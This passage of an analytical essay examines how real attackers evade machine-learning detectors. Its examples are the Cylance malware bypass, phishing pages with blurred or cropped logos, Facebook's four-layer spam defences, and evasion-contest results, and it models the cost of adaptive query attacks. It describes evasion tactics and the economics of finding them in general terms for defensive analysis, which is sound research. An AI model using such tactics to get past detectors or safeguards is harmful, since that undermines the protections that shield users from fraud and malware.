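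Adi Ashkenazy, one of the two researchers, also doubted that retraining would be simple. The model was biased in favour of programs like the one he had copied from because it had previously raised false alarms on them, so removing the bias could bring the false alarms back. Cylance's chief scientist expected a quick fix. The published accounts don't report how the fix affected false alarms.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

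The Cylance case shows what an attacker could have done, but CERT/CC and Vice describe only the researchers' tests. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for attacks by criminals. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

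They then asked a security company for the logs of its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to compare a web page's appearance with that of the site it may be imitating. In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs. For the 40 most frequently imitated sites, it was uncertain about 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples. The table shows what they found on those 100 pages.

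| Alteration | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 alterations, or about one and a half per page. None of these alterations requires a gradient or knowledge of the detector's parameters. Phishers have used blurring, cropping and similar tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image. Some of the pages may not have been attempts at evasion, since a careless phisher could also leave out a logo.

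Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers choose effective methods that need little computation over ones that need a lot. But they couldn't rule out that someone had used a gradient to make one of these pages, because a finished page doesn't show how it was made. In a 2023 talk on the paper, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Real attackers may be adaptive even if none of them computes gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, measures how the detector responds, and keeps the best version. This is a query attack, so it is adaptive even though it uses no gradients. Conversely, transfer attacks can use gradients without adapting to the target.

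We can't tell from the 100 pages which kind of attacker made them, because a phisher who blurred a logo from the start and one who blurred it after an earlier page was blocked produce the same page. To tell them apart, a company would have to follow individual phishers over time and compare their pages before and after each block.

### What evasion costs with human victims

A phishing page has to fool both a person and the detector, and an alteration that helps with one can hurt with the other. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) measured this in two studies with 470 participants in total. Each participant saw screenshots of 15 pages and judged whether each page was legitimate. One group saw ordinary phishing pages. The other saw pages the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, along with pages drawn from 28 of the 100 that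 Apruzzese and colleagues had collected.

Participants spotted the real evasive pages more easily than the ordinary phishing pages. Of the four laboratory alterations, only typing errors made pages significantly easier to spot. The other three (small images in the footer, a visible password and a new background image) deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing. The new background changed far more of the page than the typing errors did, so the number of pixels changed poorly predicted whether people noticed the change.

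The result for the real pages is less certain than the one for typing errors. The ordinary phishing pages came from a dataset released in 2018 and imitated 15 brands, while the evasive pages dated from 2022 and imitated eight, so some of the difference may not be due to evasion. Yuan and colleagues also told participants that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual.

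Other attackers can make very crude alterations and still get what they want. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and have to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The streamers crop the picture heavily or film a television screen. Viewers put up with this because they want to see the match for free.

### How little a blocked spammer learns

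An attacker can adapt only if he can tell which attempts failed and, ideally, why. The query attacks described earlier get an answer from the model every time. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe a very different situation for spammers on Facebook, where a post has to get past four layers of defence:

1. The first looks for automated activity, and so blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time.
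2. The second checks whether the account or access token is fake or stolen.
3. The third looks for behaviour unlike that of normal users, such as unusually fast posting.
4. The fourth examines the content itself, and includes the deep networks that most research papers attack.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer of defense caught him. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait and see, and its response to the same post may vary. The phishers in the previous study had even less feedback. To learn whether the detector had flagged their page, they would have had to subscribe to the security company's product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

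Suppose a new trick has a 10% chance of getting past each of four layers, independently. An attacker who can see which layers he has passed can beat them one at a time, with about 10 tries each, or 40 in total. If he sees only whether the post appeared, he has to beat all four at once. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000, so he needs 10,000 tries on average.

The layers also share information. If the second layer flags an account as suspicious but doesn't block it, the third may limit how often the account can post. Whether a post gets through can therefore depend on the account's earlier posts, even if the spammer is non-adaptive and the posts are iid. The proof given at the start shows that the altered inputs are independent, but Hoeffding's inequality needs independent errors, which independent inputs don't guarantee when the system uses an account's history. An estimate of how much spam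 gets through should treat each account, or each group of linked accounts, as one observation.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain why adapting is difficult for spammers on Facebook, but they give no success rates for the four layers, so their account doesn't show how often spammers manage it.

### When adapting pays

Suppose an attacker looks for a new trick by trial and error. Each try costs $c$ to prepare and works with probability $q$, and each failure costs a further $f$, for example because the attacker loses an account. He needs $1/q$ tries on average, and all but the last fail, so the search costs

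$$\frac{c}{q} + f\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right).$$

If the new trick raises the attacker's success rate from $p$ to $p'$ over $N$ later attempts, each worth $v$ when it succeeds, he gains $N v (p' - p)$. Adapting is worthwhile if this gain exceeds the cost of the search. The numbers in the table, including $q = 1\%$, were chosen for convenience.

| Cost of preparing a try | Search cost if failures are free | Search cost if each failure costs $5 |
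|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $10 | $505 |
| $0.01 | $1 | $496 |

A spammer with 100,000 posts to send, each worth a tenth of a cent if it gets through, earns $50 more by raising his success rate from 10% to 60%. He therefore adapts only if failures are free. A thief with one chance at an account worth $10,000 gains an expected $5,000 from the same improvement, so he adapts in all four cases. In Goodfellow's examples, described earlier, $f$ is very high for the guarded door and very low for the anonymous uploads.

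Apruzzese and colleagues similarly argue that professional spammers have to post in bulk because a single spam post earns very little. A spammer could instead post rarely and carefully imitate a normal user, but the researchers expect few to do this because it takes a lot of effort for little return.

An attacker with a private copy of the detector can fail without consequence and see each result immediately. Skylight's researchers had such a copy, and any attacker can get one if the detector runs on users' own devices. Attackers could also steal a copy. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that breaking into the computer that stores a model is easier than copying the model through carefully chosen queries.

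Two contests provide some measurements of attackers' effort. In 2021 contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, each of which returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organizers ranked them by who had used the fewest queries. The third column gives queries in units of 70, the number needed to check every page against every detector once.

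| Rank | Queries | Equivalent full checks | First and last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 4.6 | Days 31 and 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 4.9 | Days 31 and 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 8.7 | Days 5 and 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 143 | Days 17 and 42 |

The third-place team was one person, who finished in 12 days. The winners were two people who finished on the last day of the contest, so they probably did much more work than the third-place team, though they used about half as many queries. Apruzzese and colleagues estimate eight times as much work, but nobody recorded how much the winners worked before day 31. The fourth-place team probably used an automated search, which needed many queries but little human effort.

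The winners said they first considered using queries to copy the detectors, but gave up the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. The ranking rule's penalty on queries therefore seems to have moved them from automated adaptation to expert guesswork. The penalty didn't stop them, though they got much better feedback than a real phisher does.

In a malware contest the year before, contestants had to alter 50 malicious programs without breaking them. The winning defence, which included a component designed to catch attackers who adapt through queries, stopped 77% of the submitted files. But the winning attackers used a fixed attack, repackaging the files in a simple and already well-known way, and got all 50 past every detector, including that one.

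### Whether automation makes adapting cheaper

In the search-cost table, making each try ten times cheaper cuts the cost of the search by 90% when failures are free, but by less than 2% when each failure costs $5. Automation should therefore help most against products an attacker can test privately and services that allow anonymous queries. Nasr and colleagues ran their automated search against language models under similar conditions, since failed attempts had no consequences for the attacker.

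Automation could also raise $q$, because a program that proposes better changes needs fewer tries and fails less often. If each try costs 10 cents and each failure costs $5, raising $q$ from 1% to 10% cuts the cost of a search from $505 to $46, and the spammer with $50 to gain would adapt. Replacement accounts may also become cheaper if software can create them, although Facebook's second layer is meant to catch fake accounts.

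Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the most effort in an attack goes into building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common trait a defender could recognise, rather than into computing an adversarial example. He bet that if criminals used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours and force the attackers to rewrite the tool. Berlin was judging his own company's abilities. Battista Biggio, an academic researcher, replied that the outcome depends on the attack, because some attacks make only legitimate changes to a file.

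If Berlin is right about the costs, the most important question about automation is whether it makes that engineering cheaper. Language models that write code have probably made it cheaper since 2022. All the field data here are from 2022 or earlier, so attackers may now reuse old techniques less often than the data suggest.

### How long a trick lasts

A fixed attack describes an attacker well only until he or the defender changes something. The cases above suggest that the time before this happens varies widely. Vendors can react within hours or days once they know about a trick, as Berlin claimed and the Cylance fix showed. Yet attackers have kept blurring or cropping text through many generations of detectors, even though no single blurred page lasts long.

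A detector can also lose accuracy without any attacker adapting to it, so a decline after release is not, on its own, evidence that attackers are responding. Apruzzese and colleagues inspected 4,600 phishing pages about which a detector was uncertain, and about 4,500 had nothing in common with adversarial examples. These pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a company had introduced a new logo.

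Some detectors also keep detecting newer malware. Vice reports that, in a test Cylance paid the firm SE Labs to run, a 2015 version of Cylance's product detected malicious programs that first appeared in 2016 and 2018. Vice gives no detection rate. The result is compatible with Skylight's success against Cylance in 2019. The later malware was probably not written to evade Cylance in particular, so its authors were close to non-adaptive with respect to that model. Skylight, by contrast, studied the model itself and needed only one text to evade it.

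Defenders also replace detectors that researchers have broken. Miao (2023) examined a new version of Google's phishing detector after other researchers had shown how to bypass the old one. The new version reportedly produced over 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022. At that scale, even a phishing method that evades the detector for only a few days can reach many people.

### What the record leaves out

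Several researchers share Apruzzese and colleagues' view of the typical attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) judged unsophisticated attacks to be more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls simple changes made blindly the most practical attacks on network intrusion detection systems, because an outsider can't see such a system's gradients and normally can't query it. The paper bases this claim on what attackers are able to do, not on new field evidence, and cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the lack of recorded gradient attacks.

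The record also mixes crimes with demonstrations. The AI Incident Database includes the Cylance bypass, which researchers carried out. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) sorted supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It has a separate category for attacks that academics carried out without malice, where it is unclear who would want to do the same in practice.

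A larger problem is that attacks are recorded mainly when someone notices them, so attackers who adapt until nothing catches them are the least likely to appear in the record. Suppose criminals make 1,000 crude attacks and 1,000 refined ones, and defenders notice 95% of the crude attacks but only 5% of the refined ones. The record then contains 950 crude attacks and 50 refined ones, so 95% of recorded attacks are crude, although only half of all attacks were.

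The phishing study has a similar problem. The detector had been uncertain about the 100 pages and had referred them to analysts, although Yuan and colleagues describe them as having bypassed it. The most successful evasions, pages that the detector confidently classified as safe, never reached the analysts. Some gradient-based attacks would still have appeared in the sample, because many of them stop as soon as the model's classification changes, which leaves the page close to the decision boundary. The sample would have missed pages from an attacker who continued until the detector was confident they were safe.

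A company could check for such attacks by having analysts examine a random sample of the pages its detector had passed as safe. If they found no phishing in 10,000 pages, they could be 95% confident that phishing made up less than 0.03% of all passed pages. At hundreds of thousands of pages a month, dozens of attacks could still succeed.
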